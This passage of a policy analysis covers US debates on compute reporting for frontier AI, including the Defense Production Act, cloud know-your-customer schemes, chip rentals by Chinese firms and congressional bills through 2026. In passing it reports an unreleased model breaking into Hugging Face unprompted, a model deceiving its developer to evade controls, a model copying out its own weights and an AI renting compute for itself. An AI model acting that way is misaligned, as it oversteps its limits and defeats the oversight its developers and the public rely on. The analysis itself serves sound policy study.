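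The best reply is the text of the Defense Production Act, which Mehra quotes. It lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect records where necessary to administer the act, and also collect information for studies of industry. She accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" his authority from this clause, although she thinks he went beyond its purpose. Thierer and Chilson told Burchett they knew of no earlier case in which the government had used the act to extract information from companies, but there were many, including BIS's 1994 study of the AI industry.

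The single survey of January 2024 had a fairly strong legal basis. The basis for a permanent system of quarterly reports on future training runs was more doubtful, because it resembles continuous supervision more than a study of an industry. BIS defended the system by citing the needs of the armed forces, but it never issued a final rule for the courts to review.

Even if the objection is correct, it applies to only part of what Trump revoked. Biden's message to Congress, published as *House Document 118-75*, based the duty to report foreign cloud customers on the national emergency over cyberattacks. Congress could also answer the objection by passing a law, which Rounds said he would prefer. He told reporters that Biden's intentions were not the problem. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat at the March hearing, replied that Congress had not passed any of its AI bills and that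 the president had to fill the gap. Congress's failure to legislate doesn't widen the meaning of an old law, though Connolly's argument may be a good political excuse.

In February 2026, the press reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless Amodei accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, protested in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*. They said that Congress had passed the act to mobilise industry in emergencies, and that Hegseth wanted to use it "to extort American companies" that refused to help with surveillance or autonomous weapons. The two Democrats were appealing to the act's original purpose, much as Republicans had done two years earlier.

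A threat doesn't settle what the act allows, but it does make the overreach argument harder to use selectively. If the government can use the act to make a company remove safeguards from a model, it is difficult to see why it could not also make the company describe the model. A critic of Biden's order could reply that the act is meant for supplying the armed forces, not for safety reporting. That distinction is fair, but it justifies an order to deliver a product sooner much better than an order to change what the product will do. The episode also supports a warning from the March hearing, where Chilson said that Biden's order contained "no limiting principle" and Thierer agreed with Mace that a future government could use the same reasoning to demand secrets from any new industry.

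The act's future is uncertain because Congress must periodically renew most of the powers it grants. Mehra noted in January 2025 that a renewal was due that year and lawmakers were already fighting over how much power to leave the president. Any new reporting duty based on the act would depend on the terms of renewal.

### A target list for spies

Mace also warned that the reports would be dangerous to hold. She used a phrase from John Villasenor, a Brookings fellow, who had said the order could create a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers. She asked whether the Commerce Department, whose secretary's email account had been hacked the year before, could be trusted with the "crown jewel secrets" of the most powerful AI systems. Thierer and Chilson said no, and Turner Lee said yes.

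The risk was real, but greater for some reports than for others. A report on a cluster would have revealed little, because a building that houses 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide and a foreign intelligence service could probably find it without seeing what the company filed with the Commerce Department. Mace herself told the hearing about an American company that photographs the whole Earth every day from more than 200 satellites and uses AI to find objects within minutes.

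Reports from developers, by contrast, would have described how a company protected its model weights and which dangerous abilities its testers had found, and both would be useful to a thief. That risk is a strong reason to ask fewer questions and guard the answers better. It is a weaker reason to collect nothing, at least for someone who supports export controls, since BIS already holds confidential files on who buys American chips and how many. Brian Mast's release of BIS licensing records on 19 November 2026 shows that such files can be exposed through politics as well as hacking.

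### From reporting to licensing

McMorris Rodgers said the reporting duty "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, told her committee that it was "really just an information gathering exercise", Axios reported. Khan was right about the text of the order, but McMorris Rodgers was predicting what the duty would lead to, and a government that knows about a dangerous model will find it hard not to act.

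Later events support her prediction, but they are awkward for hawks because the power that came closest to a government veto over American AI grew out of the export controls they had supported. In June 2026, BIS used export law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models. No reporting duty was in force at the time, and the one hawks had feared had ended seventeen months earlier.

Cruz also objected to licensing on commercial grounds. In the Senate Commerce Committee's July 2024 statement *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused leading AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products and placing former employees in government to write the rules. He argued that this would protect those companies from competition and drive innovation "across the Pacific to China". In a passage Thierer read to the March hearing, the attorneys general likewise predicted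 that federal supervision would "further entrench large incumbents".

This argument is stronger against a rule that every developer has to follow, since a large company can afford lawyers and a small one can't, than against the 10^26 threshold. The threshold would have exempted start-ups with smaller models, though the Commerce Secretary could have lowered it later. Cruz's suspicion of the companies also has some support. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing before release and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. That is the licensing system Cruz had predicted a leading developer would want. It doesn't show that Amodei wanted it for the reasons Cruz suspected, or that a duty to report leads to licensing.

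### Censorship and the rules on bias

Many conservatives objected to the reporting duty because of the order that contained it. Biden's order also told agencies to fight discrimination by algorithms and listed disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI. In a passage quoted by Fox News, the attorneys general warned that federal control could serve "political ends, such as censoring responses in the name of combatting 'disinformation.'" At the March hearing, Mace asked whether developers should have to hand over test results about politics or religion. Thierer feared what he called jawboning, in which officials use private information to pressure a company without issuing a formal order.

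Cochrane argued in the Washington Examiner that agencies had gained closed-door access to the most powerful models and could demand "fixes" before release. He cited Google's Gemini, which had produced images of black Nazis, as an example of what happens when developers try too hard to correct bias. The example shows that a company can distort its own product for political reasons, but not that the government asked it to. Section 4.2 required companies to share test results, not to give officials access to the models, and the dangers it listed concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. But BIS had reserved the right to ask about other matters, so a conservative who distrusted the Biden administration had no firm guarantee that the questions would not be political.

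A narrower law could have provided that guarantee, and some of Trump's allies want something close to it. Mahmood and Burtell oppose laws that dictate what a model says, but they want Congress to make companies disclose what they have done. Companies would have to publish serious security incidents and their own tests for abilities that could threaten national security. Publication would go further than Biden's order in one respect, since the reports to BIS were confidential. Mahmood has been more cautious about government testing. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* (2026), he welcomed Trump's June 2026 order because it would let security agencies test the most powerful models in a "voluntary and timely manner".

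Within days of the revocation of Biden's order, Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told the Washington Examiner that the order was a "litany of vague and burdensome" rules and that regulating AI as a whole was premature. But he also said that some basic ability to monitor the top laboratories was "essential for national security".

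## National-security arguments for compute reporting at home

A China hawk who doesn't share the safety advocates' fear of losing control of AI can still agree with Hammond that the government should monitor the top laboratories. Hawks want to keep American computing power away from China, and Chinese companies have rented plenty of it abroad. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged the House China committee in April 2026 to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). One loophole is inside the United States, where export law has little force, and closing it would require the government to know who is using American data centres.

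Domestic reporting could also help the government protect models from theft, prepare for sudden advances, plan for electricity and defence needs, and catch insiders and saboteurs.

### Renting chips that China cannot buy

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rental trade. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s. Tan points out that INF Tech had far too few chips to train a frontier model from scratch. Tencent's deal covered enough, since 15,000 B200s at 40 per cent utilisation could finish a 10^26-operation training run in about three months. *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* (Osawa and Holmes) reported that the two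 American companies were also offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers outside China.

The US government knew surprisingly little about how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. In August 2026, nearly four years after the first chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still mapping the practice, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that drew attention to the gap.

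The November 2026 rule closed much of the gap outside the United States. Chinese companies expected it and tried to rent capacity abroad before Washington acted, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The rule requires a licence only above its compute threshold, but chip sellers then went further. They told specialist AI cloud companies that they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

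Selling chips to a company that operates in the United States is not an export, Tan explains, even if the company's parent is foreign. The November rule probably still lets Chinese firms use restricted chips in American data centres. BIS (2026) said the rule was aimed at "data centers in third countries", and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) also describes controls on foreign data centres. According to Engadget, ByteDance has already used restricted Nvidia chips inside the United States, and Alibaba and Tencent have their own American data centres, so they would not need to rent from an American company. Tan warns that restricting access only to foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to try American ones.

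There is little evidence that many Chinese developers rent computing power in the United States. Tan thinks they probably do, but that they prefer third countries because American intelligence agencies can see more of what happens in the United States. That is an argument for continuing to allow these rentals. American surveillance law lets the government collect information from cloud companies about foreigners abroad, so Chinese training runs in the United States give it a chance to learn what Chinese developers can do. Even hawks who prefer surveillance to a ban need to know which customers to monitor.

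The government may also need to know what those customers are training, though this is less obvious. A simple ban on Chinese renters would require only their identities, but the November rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). ByteDance can rent chips to choose videos for its users but not to train a large chatbot, so somebody has to find out which it is doing.

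### Cloud companies as record keepers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed giving that job to the cloud companies, in the same month that Biden signed his order. The government would set a threshold in total operations, at about the amount of compute behind the leading models of the day. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can calculate when a customer is getting close. For H200s at 40 per cent utilisation, a 10^26 run takes

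10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) = about 70 million chip-hours.

Before a customer crossed the threshold, the cloud company would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the customer or holds at least 25 per cent of it. The company would check this information against government registers and ask what the compute was for. It would report any customer that fitted a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs would include strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than current leading models need.

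*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further. Biden's order had cloud companies check only foreign customers, and the paper proposed adding records of domestic customers who train at frontier scale. The companies could also check that customers were following the rules and cut off those who were not. The team included a researcher from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank that takes a firm line on China.

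According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can probably tell from billing and basic technical data, without reading the customer's code, how much compute a job used and whether it was training a model or running a finished one. It cannot tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, and Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. A Chinese company might therefore avoid detection by falsely claiming to be training a very large recommendation system.

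Cloud oversight appeals to hawks because access can be revoked. Washington cannot recall a chip once it is in Shenzhen, but a cloud company can shut out a customer in minutes. Egan and Heim used this point to argue against a blanket ban on Chinese renters, which they thought would make American companies lose market share and push China towards its own hardware. Supporters of a ban would still need the records that cloud oversight provides to enforce it.

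Egan and Heim based their model on banking, where reporting rules have a mixed record. American banks largely ignored their duty to report large transactions until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Bank customers learned to split deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, and an AI developer could similarly split a project between cloud companies. Those companies might struggle to detect this because antitrust law can restrict what competitors tell each other about customers. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. Checks on a handful of very large compute customers would cost a tiny fraction of that, but the banks' experience will not reassure people who worry that small reporting requirements will expand.

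### A shell company rents 20,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese developer sets up a company in Delaware, with an American director and a plausible website, and the company rents 20,000 H200s from an American cloud provider. At 40 per cent utilisation the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so a 10^26 training run takes

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

Under export rules alone, what officials learn depends on where the chips are. In Malaysia, 20,000 H200s would have a total processing performance of about 316 million, some 26 times the November threshold. Anyone who supplied them knowing that the customer's parent was Chinese would need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later switches them to a Chinese customer. But nobody would apply for a licence without discovering the Chinese parent, and officials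 would then see only the monthly reports that exporters file on chips for American-headquartered companies in Malaysia. If the chips were in Texas, officials would see nothing, because they had not left the country.

Egan and Heim's customer checks would work the same way in Texas as in Malaysia. A diligent provider might notice that the Delaware company had no obvious source of money, or that its engineers were logging in from Shanghai, and report it. But a well-prepared front company could still pass. Tan mentions anonymous shell companies and private networks that hide a user's location, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes Chinese firms that appear to have obtained advanced chips through intermediaries. Providers would also get less government help than Egan and Heim had reason to expect. Egan and Heim cited a new federal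 requirement that companies name their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

Biden's reporting system would have handled this case badly. The Delaware company would have had to tell BIS about its own training run, which a front for a Chinese laboratory would presumably not have done. The 20,000 chips are only a fifth of the order's cluster threshold, which at first also applied to the duty to report foreign customers' training runs. So unless the chips were part of a much larger cluster, the provider would not have had to tell officials anything either.

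Officials would have had a better chance of detecting undisclosed training runs if every compute provider had reported each run above 10^26 operations, as the proposal by Heim and colleagues would allow. They could then have compared the providers' list with the developers' reports and noticed any company that had used 70 million chip-hours without explaining why.

| Rule | What officials would learn | How the front could avoid discovery |
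|---|---|---|
| Export rules, chips in Malaysia | Shipments to the provider, and the Chinese parent if the supplier finds it | Hide the parent |
| Export rules, chips in Texas | Nothing | It would not need to |
| Customer checks | The stated owners, if the provider finds something suspicious | Use false owners |
| Reports by developers | Plans for the next six months, if the company files | Stay silent |
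| Reports by providers on all large training runs | Customer, dates and amount of compute | Split the run between providers |

Checks on foreign customers alone would miss this company because it claims to be American. This makes it hard for hawks to catch Chinese renters without bothering domestic ones, since a provider can't tell them apart until it has checked.

### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training, and China could run a stolen model on far less hardware than it would need to train one. Supporters of chip controls should therefore worry about theft. Export law offers limited protection, because making model weights a controlled category does not stop espionage. The November rule also removed the category for weights that the Diffusion Rule had created, according to Morrison Foerster.

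Supporters of reporting argue that counterintelligence officers cannot help protect model weights without knowing where the weights are and how well the developer guards them. Heim and colleagues add that the weights often sit on a cloud company's machines, so a developer's security can be no better than its provider's. A compute threshold is a sensible way to choose which models to protect, because a thief saves more by stealing a model that cost more to train.

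But the government can already find the leading American laboratories without requiring them to report. It may lack a way to make them fix poor security, and Biden's order didn't provide one. The order required companies to describe their protections, however bad these were, and the descriptions would have interested spies. Reports on the weights also wouldn't prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. American laboratories have accused Chinese firms of doing this, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research institute in Washington.

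A rule setting minimum security standards for very large models would do more to prevent theft than a reporting requirement. The government would still need to know which companies the rule covered, so companies would have to do some reporting anyway.

### Warning of a sudden advance

Egan and Heim expected customer checks to alert officials to sudden advances in AI. A lab that rents several times more compute than anyone has used before is probably about to produce something new. Under BIS's 2024 proposal, officials would have learned of a large training run as much as six months before it began. BIS started tracing the compute rentals behind Kimi K3 only after the model was released.

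This matters to hawks because a model good at finding software flaws is useful to Chinese intelligence and criminals as well as the Pentagon. With a few months' notice, officials could arrange tests, warn banks and power companies, and get the worst flaws repaired before release. They could do all this without the power to block the model, which is the power opponents of reporting fear most.

Compute indicates how large a model is, but only roughly what it can do. An official who learned of a training run of 10^26 operations would not know whether the resulting model would be better at harmless tasks or dangerous ones. Some dangerous models also need little compute, as Egan and Heim acknowledge about specialised biological models. A compute report would be useful mainly as a prompt to ask the developer for test results, so the government would need people who could understand them.

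The government tried relying on voluntary disclosure in June 2026, when Trump asked developers to submit models for a 30-day test before release. According to FDD, the arrangement appeared to collapse within the month, after Anthropic released a model called Fable without going through it. The government then restricted exports of Fable and a related model for about three weeks. FDD criticized this "self-induced whiplash" and wanted a standard way to share advanced capabilities with allies, but it did not ask for compute reporting. Still, the episode complicates the case for voluntary notice, because the government ended up using a much harsher measure than a reporting requirement.

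### Power grids and defence plans

A country that expects AI to matter in war has reason to know how much computing power it has and where. Heim and colleagues write that cloud records could reveal national trends in compute use. Defence planners might want to know which clusters could take over urgent military work, and energy planners need to know where the next very large customer will connect to the grid.

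Energy planners are getting information about large computing sites anyway. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has told the body that sets grid reliability standards to propose registration rules for large computing loads by 31 December 2026, according to Modern Action's *FERC ordered reliability rules for data centers and other large computing loads* (2026). The rules will also cover cryptocurrency mines, because a building's effect on the grid depends on how much electricity it uses. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, which its owner has to arrange with the local power company.

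Defence planning is a poor reason to ask anyone about training runs. Planners would want a few details that a power company doesn't have, such as the type of chip and the speed of the network. A short register of large clusters would give them these details without needing to cover models.

### Insiders and sabotage

An employee with the right access could copy a model's weights, tamper with its training or use the company's chips for a secret project. Heim and colleagues note that AI companies' reports about themselves may be unreliable, since the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. A rogue employee of the developer would find it harder to alter a cloud company's usage records than the developer's own, and investigators could use the cloud records after an incident to work out who ran which jobs. Egan and Heim also raise the possibility that an AI system might try to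 rent extra computing power for itself, and suggest that providers make sure every customer is a genuine legal entity.

Usage records would catch an employee who ran a large secret training job, but they are less likely to reveal theft or sabotage. Copying a model's weights takes almost no computing power, and a saboteur might need to change only a few lines of code. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover developers that own their data centres, but those companies would be keeping records on themselves, which makes the records less independent and a weak check on their staff.

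Preventing sabotage from outside is mainly a matter of securing buildings, networks and equipment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has asked the federal energy regulator to combine reform of the slow process for connecting large data centres to the grid with security standards for AI data centres. This could appeal to developers, who badly want electricity, as well as to hawks. It also works without a training threshold.

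### Who would have to report

The enforcement argument justifies identity checks on every customer who rents very large amounts of compute, including those who say they are American. It doesn't justify asking Google about its own training plans, because Google isn't suspected of being a front for a Chinese company. Requiring providers to report all large rentals would catch more fronts than letting them decide which customers look suspicious, but it would also give BIS information about the work of honest American start-ups.

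Protecting model weights requires security standards at a few companies, and the government could set some of these through its own contracts. Planners need a register of data centers. Investigators of insider crime need records they can request after an incident, so providers could keep them without sending them to the federal government.

Only the need for warning of dangerous advances justifies routine reports from every developer above a threshold. Such an advance could come from an American laboratory with American owners, its own chips and no foreign customers, and checks on Chinese renters of computing power would not reveal it. A legal duty to report matters when a company would rather release its model before talking to the government. A critic can reply that there are few such laboratories and that officials could telephone them, but that would work only with a company that wanted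 to help.

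## What bills and votes show

Congress could pass a law requiring unwilling developers to report large training runs, but neither chamber has ever held a roll-call vote on such a requirement. Members have voted several times on China's access to chips, and hawks have usually won by wide margins. But none of the chip bills described here had become law by early December 2026.

### Bills on chips and cloud access

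Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren promoted the GAIN AI Act in 2025. It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China or other countries under an American arms embargo, and to certify in each licence application that they had done so. The Senate included the measure in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which it passed by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House backing. Negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final bill. A month later, BIS met part of Banks's aim by telling applicants to show that H200 exports would not leave American customers short of chips.

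Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons, giving Congress 30 days to block a licence before a sale went ahead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to two in January 2026, six weeks after Trump agreed to the H200 sales. Banks champions the measure in the Senate, where the current version would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS could keep licensing the H200 because it is a generation older, but Congress would see each licence first.

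Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It would let BIS require a licence when a foreign customer uses controlled chips over the internet, such as by renting them. This could cover chips in Texas as well as Malaysia.

These bills apply based on how powerful a chip is, where it goes and who uses it. They do not set a threshold for the size of a training run, and they rely on information from exporters, cloud companies or BIS itself.

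### Bills on American developers

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act addressed both chip controls and domestic compute oversight. Mitt Romney introduced it with four colleagues in December 2024. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud services, and set a capacity threshold for data centres. In April, Romney and three of these colleagues had published an outline that set the threshold for models at 10^26 operations. They wanted developers to notify the government when they started work on such a model and to get a licence before releasing it. Romney, a hawk, was proposing the kind of licensing system that other hawks feared would follow from Biden's reporting requirement. The bill expired with the old Congress on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Trump revoked Biden's order.

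Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and give the department code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. Biden's order required much less and carried far smaller penalties. A year later, the two senators were still asking for a vote. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

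In June 2026 House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that used a different trigger. Its main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These companies would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would cover the security of unreleased weights and the danger that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Companies would also have to report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI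 models. Axios' *AI+ Government* put CAISI's proposed funding at $100 million a year.

A revenue test is easy to apply because companies already count their revenue, but it would exempt a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue, however large its training runs.

Obernolte and Trahan partly fixed this in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors. The bill again defines a frontier model as one that uses more than 10^26 operations, but it bases each developer's obligations on its finances. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, describes a "large" developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A further tier covers very large developers.

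The spending test excludes more companies than the compute threshold does. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H200 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that comes to

70 million × $2.50 = $175 million.

A developer could therefore pay for five such runs in three years and stay below $1 billion if it spent little on anything else. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, sees its narrow reach as a strength. He said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and spares smaller firms federal red tape. His argument addresses Cruz's complaint that AI rules protect big companies from small ones, and it may explain why a Republican was willing to lead the bill.

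Large developers would need an independent audit every year. When a developer released a new frontier model, it would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and risks and give the government an unredacted copy. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors and receive reports of critical safety incidents. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists four critical incidents: theft of or unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a planned test, to get around controls.

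The government would learn more about dangerous behaviour from this than from Biden's quarterly forms, but the report on a model could arrive as late as the day of release, without the months of warning that BIS's 2024 proposal offered. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

Anthropic confidentially circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The draft was less strict than the FRONTIER Act because auditors would not need a licence, and officials would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before they could stop a model.

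| Measure | What triggers it | What companies or officials must report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chip performance and destination | Certification that American buyers came first | Negotiators dropped it in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip performance and destination | Licences, to Congress | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign use of a controlled chip | Licence applications | Passed the House; similar wording due in the defence bill |
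| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Compute and data-centre capacity | Work on frontier models | Expired in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training compute | Code, data and weights on request | No vote |
| Great American AI Act | Mainly revenue | Risk plans and safety incidents | Draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Training compute, then spending and revenue | Model reports, audits and safety incidents | In committee |

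None of the domestic bills uses capability alone to decide who it covers, probably because developers can't be sure what a model will do until they have trained it.

### Hawley, Banks and their colleagues

| Member | Chips and cloud access for China | Oversight of American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Republican | Proposed a near-complete break with China in AI | Co-wrote the Risk Evaluation Act |
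| Jim Banks, Republican | Led the GAIN AI Act and champions AI OVERWATCH in the Senate | Asked officials when reporting should be compulsory |
| Mitt Romney, Republican, retired | Put chips and cloud services in his oversight bill | Led the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democrat | Backed the GAIN AI Act and the chip measures of 2026 | Led none of these bills |
| Brian Mast, Republican | Wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act | Led none of these bills |
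| Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat | Led none of these bills | Wrote the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| Mike Johnson, Republican, Speaker | House leaders agreed to put chip measures in the defence bill | Warned against burdensome rules and planned no vote before the election |
| Ted Cruz, Republican | Condemned the Diffusion Rule | Led the Senate push to pause state AI laws, then negotiated over a safety bill |

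Hawley is the clearest example of a hawk who supports both chip export controls and domestic compute oversight. He has put his name to a bill whose mandatory requirements start at the same number of operations as Biden's.

Banks, one of the Senate's leading chip hawks, has been more careful. In May 2026, sixteen months after Trump ended the reporting duty, he raised the question of whether some version of it was necessary in a letter to five senior officials, including Kratsios and Lutnick, about Mythos and what might follow it. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026) reproduces the letter. Banks asked when AI companies should be "expected or mandated" to give the government national-security information, including their own test results, and what officials needed to know before a model's release. He also asked what would happen if a company refused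 to share anything for financial or political reasons.

Banks's reasons were hawkish. He thinks the most important threshold in AI may be a system that does AI research better than people and so builds stronger successors. He wants America to reach that threshold before China, but he doubts that anyone yet knows how to control such systems. He rejected both a laissez-faire approach and rules so heavy that America would lose its lead.

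In June, Banks wrote to the administration again, asking officials to consider that AI might learn to improve itself without human help and to allow for this in any voluntary federal testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). He supported Trump's new order on AI and cybersecurity and called it a blueprint for dealing with other risks. The letter is good evidence that a hawk can share safety advocates' central fear, but weaker evidence of what hawks think about compulsory reporting, because Banks tied his request to a voluntary scheme.

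Banks's August letter went further, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, without anyone telling it to. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own system was responsible. In Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), he asked how the government could close an "undisclosed models loophole", a phrase he took from the America First Policy Institute, which had praised Trump a year earlier for revoking Biden's order. A compute threshold is an obvious way to close this loophole, because it applies when a company trains a model, whether or not the model is disclosed. Banks asked about a "FINRA for AI" instead of a threshold, referring to the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

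The incidents that Banks, a hawk, listed in May are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, which safety groups helped to shape. He wanted to know how companies should tell the government about China stealing a model's weights, a model trying to copy its own weights out, or unexpected behaviour that threatens national security.

Sponsorship is still a poor guide to what most members think. Members risk little by putting their names on a bill, especially when nobody expects a vote, and they may care about only one part of it. Members who sponsor nothing may just sit on other committees. Because neither chamber has voted on domestic reporting, hundreds of members have no record on it.

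Party leaders are partly responsible for that. Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reported, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A single objection can stop such an attempt, so this doesn't show how the Senate would have voted.

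Cruz is harder to classify than his speeches suggest. He spent part of 2026 negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. When the talks stalled, he told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated" and that a committee could not take up the bill until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### State laws as a bargaining chip

Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, has tested the alliance between hawks and safety advocates more than any compute bill. It also affects compute thresholds, because states began writing the 10^26-operation threshold from Biden's order into their own laws after Trump revoked the order. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue. A federal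 law that cancelled such state laws without replacing them would remove the only thresholds of this kind that bind American developers.

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's tax and spending bill, a small part of which barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she hadn't known the provision was there.

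Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where he linked the pause to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations, then agreed to support the pause if he cut it to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. She abandoned the deal a day later and joined Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the pause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

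The margin of the vote overstates support for the alliance. Cruz himself voted to delete the pause once he knew he had lost. Hawley and the safety groups had fought it alongside governors, state attorneys general, children's campaigners and the music industry, and many of these opponents had no interest in frontier models. Senators refused to let Congress cancel state laws and offer nothing in return, but the vote is not evidence that all 99 who voted for deletion wanted compute thresholds.

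The fight over pre-emption returned in the autumn, when Trump and House Republican leaders tried to add it to the defence bill that was also meant to include the GAIN AI Act. The White House and much of the technology industry wanted pre-emption and disliked the chip measure, while hawks such as Banks and most safety groups wanted the chip measure. Both provisions were dropped from the bill in early December, though no one announced a trade of one for the other. Hawks did get a lesser measure, new limits on American investment in Chinese technology.

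Trump then acted alone, agreeing to the H200 sales on 8 December and signing an order against state AI laws on 11 December. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and put some of their federal broadband money at risk. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The administration had called Biden's reporting duty a barrier to innovation, but it was now willing to discuss federal reporting if that would eliminate state rules.

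The alliance blocked pre-emption in Congress twice in 2025, but it could not pass a chip law or stop the president. An executive order can't cancel state laws by itself, and states kept writing them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. Lau and colleagues report that California added rules for certifying independent AI evaluators that September.

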